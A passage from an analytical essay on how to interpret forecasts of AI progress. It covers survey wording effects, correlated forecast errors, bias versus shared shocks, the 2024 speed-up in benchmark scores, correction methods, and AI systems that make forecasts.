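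Profession explains little of the disagreement among LEAP's experts. The organisers compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference. That is 7.8%, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between experts in the same profession, and it could come from noise or differences in knowledge.

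### When the wording changes the answer

Survey organisers can isolate the effect of wording by randomly giving people different versions of a question. Randomly chosen groups should be about equally knowledgeable on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks some respondents to give years for fixed probabilities and others to give probabilities for fixed years. In 2023, the combined forecast from those who gave years was a 50% chance that within 17 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Among those who gave probabilities, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 34 years out. Grace and colleagues report that asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

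The 17-year gap between the two versions is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which attracted much more attention. Wording alone doesn't explain that shift, because the organisers used both versions in both years. But anyone who compares ESPAI with a survey that asks only for years, or only for probabilities, could mistake a difference in wording for a difference of opinion.

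The gap between the 50% dates for every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) is even larger, at about 70 years. If both dates describe the same event, at least one will be wrong by more than 34 years, whenever the event happens.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused this gap, and the questions differed in more than one word. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may have led them to give later dates. The tasks question instead included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. Some respondents may also have thought that the two events were different. Still, the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, so it is unlikely to come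 from a few erratic answers.

In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years from the tasks question and far from the 93 years from the occupations question. But this question covered separate fields rather than all human work, so the answers don't show which of the other two estimates is better.

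#### LEAP's scenario question

Wording can also cause respondents to answer different questions without anyone noticing. LEAP asked experts how panellists will describe AI progress in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", which the organisers first reported as a probability.

The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the problem in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, after another reader had spotted it. People could have read the question in three ways, and the same beliefs lead to a different answer each time. Take an expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance:

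- If she states the chance of rapid progress, she answers 23%.
- If she states the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, she has to allow for the panel being wrong. In titotal's example, she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should then answer 36%.
- If she forecasts the share of panellists choosing "rapid", her answer depends on how many she expects in each case. Suppose she expects 80% if progress is rapid and 15% if it isn't. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is 30%.

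LEAP asked for the share of panellists and scores the answers by squared error. But the description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The organisers had also dropped a question about students' use of AI because so many people misunderstood it.

Misreading might explain why the average member of the public answered 26% for "rapid", slightly more than the average expert, although the public expected less progress than experts on most other questions. If the public misread the question more often than experts did, the comparison between the groups means little.

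The organisers defended the question by saying that in 2030 they will be able to count the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario happened. They also pointed out that their main findings rested on many other questions. Both points are fair, but readers still can't tell what the 23% means. titotal suggested asking separately for the chance of each scenario and for the panel's likely vote.

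Another reader objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. An expert who doubted that robots would manage this by 2030 had no slower option to choose. Such a list of scenarios could make everyone expect more progress than they otherwise would.

### Errors that survive averaging

Large AI surveys should contain very little independent noise after averaging. LEAP's combined distribution for work hours in 2030 had a standard deviation of 22 points. Disagreement between experts made up 47% of its variance, so their forecasts had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Even if all of that disagreement were independent noise, averaging 250 experts would reduce its standard deviation to about 1 point.

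Over nine months, the panel's average answer on how important AI will be by 2040 rose by 0.20 levels. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, as the shares reported by the Forecasting Research Institute imply, the average change for 200 experts would have a standard error of only 0.06. Independent noise therefore can't easily explain the average rise, even if it explains most of the individual changes.

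Noise that people share is a different matter. If two people's noise has a correlation of c, the average of n people has a noise variance of

variance of one person's noise × (c + (1 − c)/n)

The second term shrinks as more people join, but c doesn't. With the variance of 64 from the invented example:

| People averaged | No correlation | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
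| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 20.8 | 35.2 |
| 250 | 0.3 | 16.2 | 32.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.25, a crowd of any size can reduce noise no more than four independent people would, and at a correlation of 0.5 the limit falls to two independent people.

Forecasters who rely on the same evidence make correlated errors. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this in a study of AI programs that forecast together. Suppose half the weight in each program's error comes from shared documents and half from private ones, and both kinds are equally misleading. The errors then have a correlation of 0.5. If the programs share every document, the correlation is 1 in this simplified model, and averaging their forecasts does not reduce the error.

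Li and colleagues tested the idea on 250 prediction-market questions. Accuracy was about the same whether programs shared 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents, but fell sharply when they shared all of them. People bring different experience to the same documents, so their errors should be less alike than those of identical programs. But many AI forecasters follow the same model releases and read the same commentary, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

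A survey can also introduce an error that all its panellists share, and adding more panellists does not remove it. LEAP told everyone that people were using generative AI in 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who started from the outdated figure and expected use to double would have forecast 4%, about half of what they would have forecast from the newer one.

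Predictable error can remain in an average forecast. For inflation, Juodis and Kučinskas assume that independent noise averages out, and they attribute 10% of the average forecast's squared error for the current quarter, and 37.5% for a year ahead, to bias and misreaction. The share grows because the average forecast underreacts more to news at longer horizons. No comparable estimate exists for AI forecasts, but individual noise can't explain much of the error in an aggregate of hundreds of responses. Changing a question's wording, however, can move the aggregate forecast date by 17 years.

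## How few independent tests the record contains

Most forecasts of AI benchmark scores since 2021 have been too low, which suggests bias, but the benchmarks may not be separate tests of it. When AI as a whole advances faster than people expected, scores in mathematics, programming and reading all rise together, so forty forecasts that were too low may all have the same cause.

The four-part formula assumed that chance averages out over many questions. To drop that assumption, we can split chance into a part common to all the questions and a part specific to each. The error on a question is then

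error = B + g + v

where B is the bias, g is the shared shock, and v is everything specific to the question. Over many forecasting periods g averages zero, but within one period it has a single value.

Suppose the average error over a large set of benchmarks in one year is +15 points. A bias of 15 with no shock would produce this, but so would a bias of 5 with a shock of 10, or a bias of −5 with a shock of 20. Adding more benchmarks gives a more precise estimate of the sum of bias and shock, B + g, but doesn't help separate the two. An analyst who squares the average error will attribute 225 squared points to bias in all three cases, although the correct figure in the last two is 25.

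### Forty questions that count as two

If every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ (rho), the average of n errors is as uncertain as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 40 questions provide about as much information about bias as two independent questions would (40/20.5, or about 1.95).

| Questions asked | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
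| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 1.95 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, so going from 40 questions to 400 adds almost nothing when the correlation ρ is 0.5. In the invented benchmark example, individual errors had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, and the average over 40 independent questions had a standard error of 2.5 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 11 points, which is too large to detect a bias of 10 points.

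The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI questions. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities for such results would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the average of four independent ones would be 9.7% or lower only about 0.1% of the time. If the four questions were effectively a single test, the average would be that low about 10% of the time.

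### How strongly the errors are correlated

There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for AI forecasts, and it can't be estimated from the errors of a single period, because the shared shock moves them all equally and so doesn't add to the scatter between them. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the errors on four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives their average a standard error of 6 points if the shared shock is ignored. If the shock varies as much from year to year as the rest of the error varies between questions (ρ = 0.5), the standard error is about 13 points.

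Epoch AI measured something related, how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor explains. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts it at 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a broader set of raw scores, attributes only about half of the variation to a single factor.

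These numbers are correlations between scores, whereas ρ is the correlation between forecast errors. Scores correlate partly because newer models beat older ones on almost every benchmark, which forecasters already expect. A forecast error contains only what they didn't expect, along with noise and accidents specific to one benchmark, such as a result published on the day a question closes. So ρ could be well below 0.73. But even if ρ were 0.25, any number of questions would be equivalent to at most four independent ones.

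Different projects also forecast some of the same outcomes. In June 2022 the best score on the mathematics benchmark MATH jumped to about 50%. That one result proved both Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters in the XPT wrong. AI Digest's survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) both included questions about FrontierMath. An analyst who counts each forecast as a separate test will count the same surprise more than once.

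### Separating a bias from a shock

A bias persists from one period to the next, while shocks vary and eventually cancel out, so the number of periods matters more than the number of questions. If the shock shared by all the questions in a period has a standard deviation of 10 points, an analyst needs about ten periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias, however many questions each period contains. The periods also mustn't overlap. Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH scores for 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 at the same time, so the jump in June 2022 affected the errors of all four forecasts.

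The record of AI forecasts covers perhaps five periods. Metaculus's crowd seems to have expected slightly too much progress before mid-2021. Hypermind's forecasters expected far too little progress by June 2022, but Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 were about right on average. AI Digest's respondents were a little too low for 2025, and LEAP's panellists were much too low for 2026. Different people made the forecasts each time, so the five periods aren't repeated tests of one group.

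*Experts' earning forecasts*, a study of stock analysts, illustrates how misleading one period can be. It found that analysts were much too optimistic about company profits in the early 1990s. The bias nearly disappeared in 1993–95, grew again during the internet bubble, and was small after 2003. Someone who studied forecasts for a great many companies in just one of those periods could still have reached a conclusion that failed in the next.

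Slowdowns in progress are especially informative. Suppose forecasts are 15 points too low after an unexpected speed-up and 5 points too high after a slowdown of the same size. The bias is 5 points too low, and the shocks are +10 and −10. If the forecasts were still too low after the slowdown, the case for a large bias would be much stronger.

AI progress had one slow period that could have served as such a test. GPT-4 set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks in March 2023, and the model that broke it almost a year later scored only 0.3 points higher. But Hypermind's contest and the XPT collected their forecasts before that period, and AI Digest and LEAP collected theirs after it, so none of them compared what people expected at its start with what had happened by its end.

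Questions that don't depend on what AI can do also help separate bias from a shock. Suppose benchmark forecasts are 15 points too low on average, forecasts of AI use, which depends half as much on capability, are 10 points too low, and forecasts of AI legislation, which doesn't depend on capability, are 5 points too low. This pattern would imply a bias of 5 points and a shock of 10.

The calculation works only if the bias is the same on every subject, and Prieto's results for the Metaculus tournament suggest that it isn't. So far, results on real questions, such as those on climate technology and public concern, show only that forecasters don't guess low on everything. They could still have had a bias specific to AI capabilities, or an unlucky few years.

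### The change of pace in 2024

AI progress sped up while people were making these forecasts. The main evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked at 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

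To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date was March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines scored better than one in about 80% or 90% of the resampled sets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the more complicated model. This is good evidence for a change, but Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper.

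In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On the three measures that sped up, a separate straight line for reasoning models, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast, described the data best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where labs can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. A shock confined to those subjects would affect most benchmark forecasts, because forecasting projects ask about the same subjects.

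With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for reasoning models was rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. If the trend continued, a new record in early November would have a 90% chance of falling between about 164 and 174. That range covers eight months of progress at the new pace, so even a forecaster who knew the trend exactly could easily be wrong by several months.

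On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, at the top of the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the result "just one data point". Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, though that moved most scores by only about a point.

There may have been a second speed-up in late 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,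 so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Estimates of a recent change in the pace of progress also depend heavily on when the analyst assumes the change began. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's calculation after its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. In that calculation, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later.

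### Could forecasters have seen it coming?

Failing to predict the speed-up of 2024 was a forecasting mistake if people could have predicted it from the evidence they had. Otherwise, the resulting errors were due to chance.

There is a good case that the forecast errors were due to chance. In February 2024, someone who extrapolated from the index's previous year of data would have expected almost no progress. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend began just as people were saying that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was "hitting a wall". Even with data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow the start of the faster trend to a 17-month range.

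After the trend changed, there were serious reasons to expect it to fade. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the training behind reasoning models might extract only a millionth as much from each unit of computing power as pretraining did. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still treated a slowdown, continued progress at the same rate and a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030.

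However, Daniel Kokotajlo had predicted in 2021 that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, which is roughly what reasoning models do. Wiblin also acknowledges that AI companies had replaced one exhausted method with another several times. A forecaster could allow for a change of pace without knowing when it would come. Suppose the index is rising by 8 points a year and the evidence supports a 25% chance that the pace will double. The best forecast is then a rise of 10 points. If the pace does double, a forecast of 8 will be 8 points too low, with 2 points avoidable and 6 due to chance.

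Both arguments apply to some forecasts more than others. The 2024 speed-up can't explain the largest error on MATH, which came almost two years earlier, although a separate shock may have contributed to that error. It can explain only part of the XPT's errors on questions about 2024, because most of the period between those forecasts and their outcomes preceded the speed-up. LEAP's panellists began forecasting in 2025, when reasoning models had existed for months, so they had much more evidence of a faster trend.

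The speed-up is a better excuse for errors made around the end of 2024, when people couldn't tell whether it would last and Todd was forecasting something between the old trend and the new one. But AI Digest's respondents, who answered at that time, were only 6.6 points too low on average, so the largest errors don't match well with the speed-up Epoch AI measured. Some of those errors probably came from bias or underreaction, though we can't tell how much from a few periods.

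The faster pace may also not last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, but one of its scenarios is a return to 7-month doublings.

### How far luck can move a score

Even without shared shocks, luck can affect a score a lot when there are only a few dozen questions. In 2023 Metaculus staff examined the crowd's Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. They simulated a world in which the crowd was perfectly calibrated, where each question's chance of resolving "yes" equaled the crowd's average forecast. They repeatedly drew sets of outcomes from this world and scored the same forecasts against each set.

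The perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real crowd's score gives little reason to suspect poor calibration. The staff also grouped the forecasts by probability and calculated a 50% confidence interval for how often events in each group happened. About half of the intervals included the crowd's forecast, as they should if the crowd is calibrated. But a moderately biased crowd could also pass these tests, because there were only 64 questions.

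The simulation treats the questions as independent. If a general speed-up makes many unlikely advances happen together, calibrated forecasters will have some very bad years and more good ones than the simulation suggests. If links between questions double the standard deviation of the crowd's score without changing its average, and the scores follow a bell curve, a calibrated crowd will score worse than 0.207 more than a third of the time. The links matter less when the crowd gives some advances more than a 50% chance and others less, because a speed-up will improve its score on the first group and worsen it on the second.

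### Which questions enter the record

An earlier analyst had put the crowd's Brier score at 0.237, close to the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Metaculus staff objected that the analysis used only a small subset of the site's AI questions. The choice of questions therefore determined whether the crowd showed some skill or hardly any.

Forecasting projects also tend to ask about prominent benchmarks on which AI still scores badly, and labs work hard on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that one reason progress didn't speed up on its fourth measure, WeirdML, is that recent training hadn't focused on the restricted conditions WeirdML imposes. Forecasters might have overestimated progress in a tournament made up of neglected benchmarks.

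Some questions also resolve sooner because progress was fast. Some milestones arrive early, for example, and in October Todd could already count some forecasts for the end of 2026 as too low.

Benchmarks become less useful as AI scores approach the maximum. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One benchmark score locates an AI model to within about 0.75 points on the index, but a score of 95% locates a stronger AI model only to within about 4 points. Forecast errors also shrink near the maximum score, but large underestimates become possible again when organisers replace the benchmark with a harder one.

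Missing results can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose people make unbiased forecasts for 20 benchmarks, and the errors have a standard deviation of 12 points. If labs publish results only for the ten benchmarks on which AI most exceeded the forecasts, the average error on those ten will be about +9 points. But if the questions about the other ten resolve using old records, because nobody published a new score, those forecasts will look too high.

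An analyst needs to know why a question has no result. Leaving out a question because it isn't due yet does little harm if its due date was fixed in advance, but leaving one out because no lab reported a score could hide a case of slow progress.

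## Which correction removes which error

Adding a constant to every forecast removes bias. Shrinking the forecasts toward their average corrects overreaction, and stretching them away from it corrects underreaction. Averaging several people's forecasts reduces noise. No adjustment reduces the error due to chance, but a forecaster can allow for it by stating wider intervals.

### Shift, average, then stretch

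In the invented benchmark example, one forecaster's mean squared error of 344 consisted of 100 from bias, 36 from misreaction, 64 from noise and 144 from chance. Adding 10 points to all her forecasts removes the bias and leaves 244.

She also uses only 60% of the evidence, but correcting this by predicting larger differences between benchmarks would increase her total error. Multiplying each forecast's distance from her average by 1.67 would remove the underreaction error of 36 but raise the noise from 64 to 178, so her total error would rise from 244 to 322. The best multiplier for her is 0.93, the slope from the earlier regression, and it lowers the total only to 243.3.

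Averaging 25 such people first makes stretching worthwhile, because little noise is left to magnify. The best multiplier is then 1.62.

| Mean squared error | Uncorrected | After the shift | After the shift and the best multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One forecaster | 344 | 244 | 243.3 |
| Average of 25 | 282.6 | 182.6 | 150.9 |

The final error of 150.9 is close to 144, the minimum due to chance. The 10-point shift works equally well at any stage, but the multiplier has to come after the averaging. If a forecasting platform instead corrects each of the 25 people separately, multiplying by 0.93, and then averages the results, the error is 190, worse than the 182.6 it would get without any multiplier. Shrinking each person's forecasts reduces noise that averaging would have removed anyway, and it makes the underreaction worse.

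The opposite mistake costs more. Applying the crowd's multiplier of 1.62 to one person's forecasts raises her error from 244 to 311.

These results also assume that the 25 people's noise is independent. If they share 16 of the 64 units of noise, the three steps together reduce the error only to about 185.

Even after the best correction, the typical miss is 12.3 points, so an 80% interval should extend about 16 points on either side of the forecast. An interval half that wide would contain the outcome only 48% of the time. Widening it to the full 16 points improves the log score and the CRPS but doesn't change the mean squared error, which depends only on the central forecast. A forecaster who doubts that her past bias will persist should widen the interval further, to about 20 points each way if the bias on new questions could easily differ from the old one by 10 points.

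### What each way of combining forecasts removes

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) tested several of these remedies on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. It used the BIN model to split each gain in accuracy into lower bias, lower noise and better information.

Simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Among untrained people who worked alone, lower noise improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. But averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which together worsened the score by 0.02, so the net gain was 0.05.

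The extra bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 97%, noise can lower a forecast to 70% but can't raise it by more than 3 points, so it pulls the average towards 50%. The probit average avoids most of this bias by converting each probability into a position on a bell curve, averaging the positions and converting the result back. For forecasts of 99%, 95% and 60%, the ordinary average is 85% and the probit average is 92%. In the tournament data, the probit average reduced noise and left bias and information almost unchanged.

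A more complicated method, the regularized Bayesian aggregator, assumes that people disagree partly because of noise and partly because they know different things. If several people with different evidence all lean towards "yes", their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so the method usually pushes the average further from 50%. About half of its gain came from lower noise, and the rest from lower bias and better information.

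Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also reduced bias, overreaction and noise. They reduced error more than any other method that needs no record of past forecasts, though this result comes from two markets in a single year.

Satopää and colleagues also tested recalibration, which uses past outcomes to shift and stretch the probit average. The benchmark example used the same two corrections on a different scale. Recalibration alone did about as well as more complicated versions that also gave more weight to recent forecasts or accurate forecasters. When they combined all three adjustments, recalibration accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias. But it sometimes added noise on questions far from resolving. They suspect it was fitted partly to random patterns in the past data.

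The best method also depended on who was forecasting. The Bayesian aggregator did worse than the probit average when almost everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team, because teammates had already shared what they knew and their remaining disagreement was mostly noise. For superforecasters, the differences between methods weren't statistically significant. People who forecast AI mostly read the same announcements, so they may resemble a team more than a crowd of people working separately.

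Pushing forecasts away from 50% reduced bias in the tournament because the volunteers' probabilities were too close to 50%. None of the tournament questions were about AI, and the same correction could make AI forecasts worse. Forecasters of AI progress have often given low probabilities to things that then happened, and the correction would lower those probabilities further. For example, multiplying the log-odds of a 10% forecast by 1.5 turns it into 3.6%. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.81 to 0.93.

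### The Metaculus Prediction against the crowd

Metaculus has tried a similar correction on AI questions. Its staff compared the plain Community Prediction with the reweighted and more extreme Metaculus Prediction on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about dates or quantities.

| Average score (lower is better) | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Dates and quantities (CRPS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
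| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Making the crowd's forecasts more extreme reduced the error by 12% on yes-or-no questions but increased it by 7% on the others. The staff explained that the crowd was already overconfident on its worst questions about dates and quantities. Its distributions there were too narrow, and the correction narrowed them further. The log score penalizes overly narrow distributions more heavily than the CRPS does.

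The yes-or-no result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the Metaculus Prediction changes both the weights and the extremeness of forecasts, and the gain could have come from either. Giving more weight to accurate forecasters reduces noise, while making forecasts more extreme corrects the caution that remains after averaging. The two sets of questions also needed opposite adjustments to confidence, so a correction that works on one kind of question may not work on another, even on the same site.

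Choosing forecasters by their track records can also introduce bias. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that the forecasting group Samotsvety was relatively bullish about transformative AI, while the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were more bearish. Both groups had good records on short-term questions. An organiser who picks either group will get less noise than from the general public, but the direction of any bias will depend on which group they pick.

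### Why "no change" did so well in the XPT

A fixed rule has no noise, since it always gives the same forecast from the same data. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants with two such rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat either rule. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

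The institute attributes this partly to the kinds of questions that had resolved. Many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

The no-change rule tends to score well on rare events even when its probabilities are wrong. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 2% has a squared error of 0.0004 in every quiet year, while one who says 0% has none, so the 0% forecaster will win a two-year contest 96% of the time. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the total squared errors will be about 0.98 for the 2% forecaster and 1 for the 0% forecaster. The correct forecast then wins narrowly, but most contests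 end long before that.

The no-change rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems, was about 50% when the XPT began in June 2022 and 69.6% a year later, so a no-change forecast for 2024 was bound to be at least 19 points too low. The participants' failure to beat the rule across all subjects is therefore no reason to use it for AI.

Extending the trend is a better rule for AI. It removes noise between forecasters, but whenever the trend changes, everyone using it makes the same error. In early 2024, for example, the previous year's data on Epoch AI's capabilities index pointed to almost no progress, and then progress sped up.

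### When the old error has already gone

Most benchmark forecasts have been too low. Raising all new ones by the average past error works only if the forecasters still make the same mistake.

Adding a past error to a new forecast can make it worse, as Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts show. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, both he and Hypermind's forecasters expected slower progress than occurred in the first year, when Hypermind's forecast for MATH was 37.6 points too low. Yet his own forecast for June 2023 was slightly too high, and adding 37.6 points to it would have produced a score above 100%. Making the correction in log-odds avoids impossible scores but can still overcorrect. The first year's error was 1.94 in log-odds, and adding that to even a perfect forecast of 69.6% would have raised it to 94%.

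Benjamin Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistakes that made his early forecasts too slow, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. An analyst who fitted a correction to his early forecasts and applied it to the later ones would correct the same mistakes twice.

A constant shift doesn't reliably correct errors caused by a change in the pace of progress. Suppose forecasters expect a capability index to rise by 8 points a year, and it rises by 16. Their forecasts will be 8 points too low after one year and 16 points too low after two. Adding 8 points to every forecast corrects the one-year forecasts but only half the error in the two-year ones. If the forecasters then adopt the faster pace, the shift makes their forecasts 8 points too high. If progress then slows back to 8 points a year, their one-year forecasts will be 8 points too high even without the shift,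 and the shift will double that error and quadruple the squared error.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the evaluation group METR guessed in autumn 2026 that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right and the effect grows as AI improves, a shift in forecasts fitted to errors from 2025 will be too small. If the estimate is wrong or progress runs into an obstacle, the same shift could be too large for forecasters who have already moved their dates.

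Correcting for part of a group's past average error is safer than correcting for all of it. If groups' biases have a standard deviation of 10 points around zero, and the shock shared by all the questions in a period also has a standard deviation of 10, then the best estimate is that half of a +15 average error in one period, or 7.5 points, is bias. Correcting by the full error would leave a mean squared error of 100 from misjudged bias, the same as making no correction, while correcting by half would leave 50. If the average error were +15 over four separate periods, the best correction would be 12 points, assuming the forecasters hadn't adjusted in the meantime.

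### Testing a correction on later questions

An analyst can test a shift with simple arithmetic. If she adds s points to every forecast, the mean squared error on new questions changes by

s² − 2s × (average error on the new questions)

The shift therefore helps only if the new forecasts' average error before the shift is more than half of s. A 10-point upward shift improves forecasts that are 6 points too low on average but harms forecasts that are 4 points too low.

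Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for AI benchmarks, but the published figures allow a crude one. Hypermind's forecasts for MATH and the exam benchmark MMLU were 24 points too low on average in 2022, while those from AI Digest's respondents for 2025 were 6.6 points too low. Adding 24 points to the AI Digest forecasts would have raised their mean squared error from 152 to about 420. Fitting the correction in log-odds instead would also have made them worse.

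Someone who responded to that result by shifting later forecasts up by 6.6 points would soon have made the opposite mistake. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. By Todd's figures, the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, so the shifted forecast would still have been at least 32 points too low. These comparisons show that a correction can transfer badly from one project to the next, but they involve different people and benchmarks, so they can't show how well one would work within a single stable panel.

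A proper test of a correction needs a panel that answers similar questions repeatedly. The analyst should choose the correction using only questions that resolved before the new forecasts were made, publish it, and apply it unchanged. She should also keep the uncorrected forecasts and score both versions on the same questions. Comparing this year's corrected forecasts with last year's uncorrected ones could mislead if this year's questions were easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes one way to adjust scores for difficulty, but using the same questions makes that unnecessary.

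Satopää and colleagues used a weaker test. They left out one question at a time, fitted the correction to all the others and scored it on the missing one. This keeps the answer being predicted out of the fit, but the fit still includes answers to questions that resolved at the same time or later. If a general speed-up raised every AI score in one year, a correction fitted to the other questions from that year would reflect the speed-up and score better than it could have if fitted in advance.

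In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 AI language models for probabilities on questions from the prediction site Manifold. He fitted two ways of weighting the models to 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025, then scored them on 94 that resolved later. Both had lower Brier scores than every individual model and every standard average, so weights based on past performance can carry over to new questions. A simple weighted combination did about as well as a neural network. The questions covered politics, technology and current events, so we can't tell from his result whether a correction for slow AI forecasts would carry over too.

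Shared shocks also make the test slow. If detecting a bias takes about ten separate periods, as in the earlier calculation, a panel that scores itself once a year would need a decade. Shorter horizons would give more periods, but a correction that works for six-month forecasts may not work for forecasts for 2030.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast too, and can cheaply produce many consistent forecasts. They are usually language models that search for news and data, and forecasters often combine several models. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions.

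The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. De Neufville (2026) adds in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, though he has worked with a company that makes one.

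The comparison is limited because the institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and reports that professional forecasters have beaten AI by a large margin in Metaculus's quarterly contests. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. *The copier line* compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices that forecasters had been shown, and found that 437 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price.

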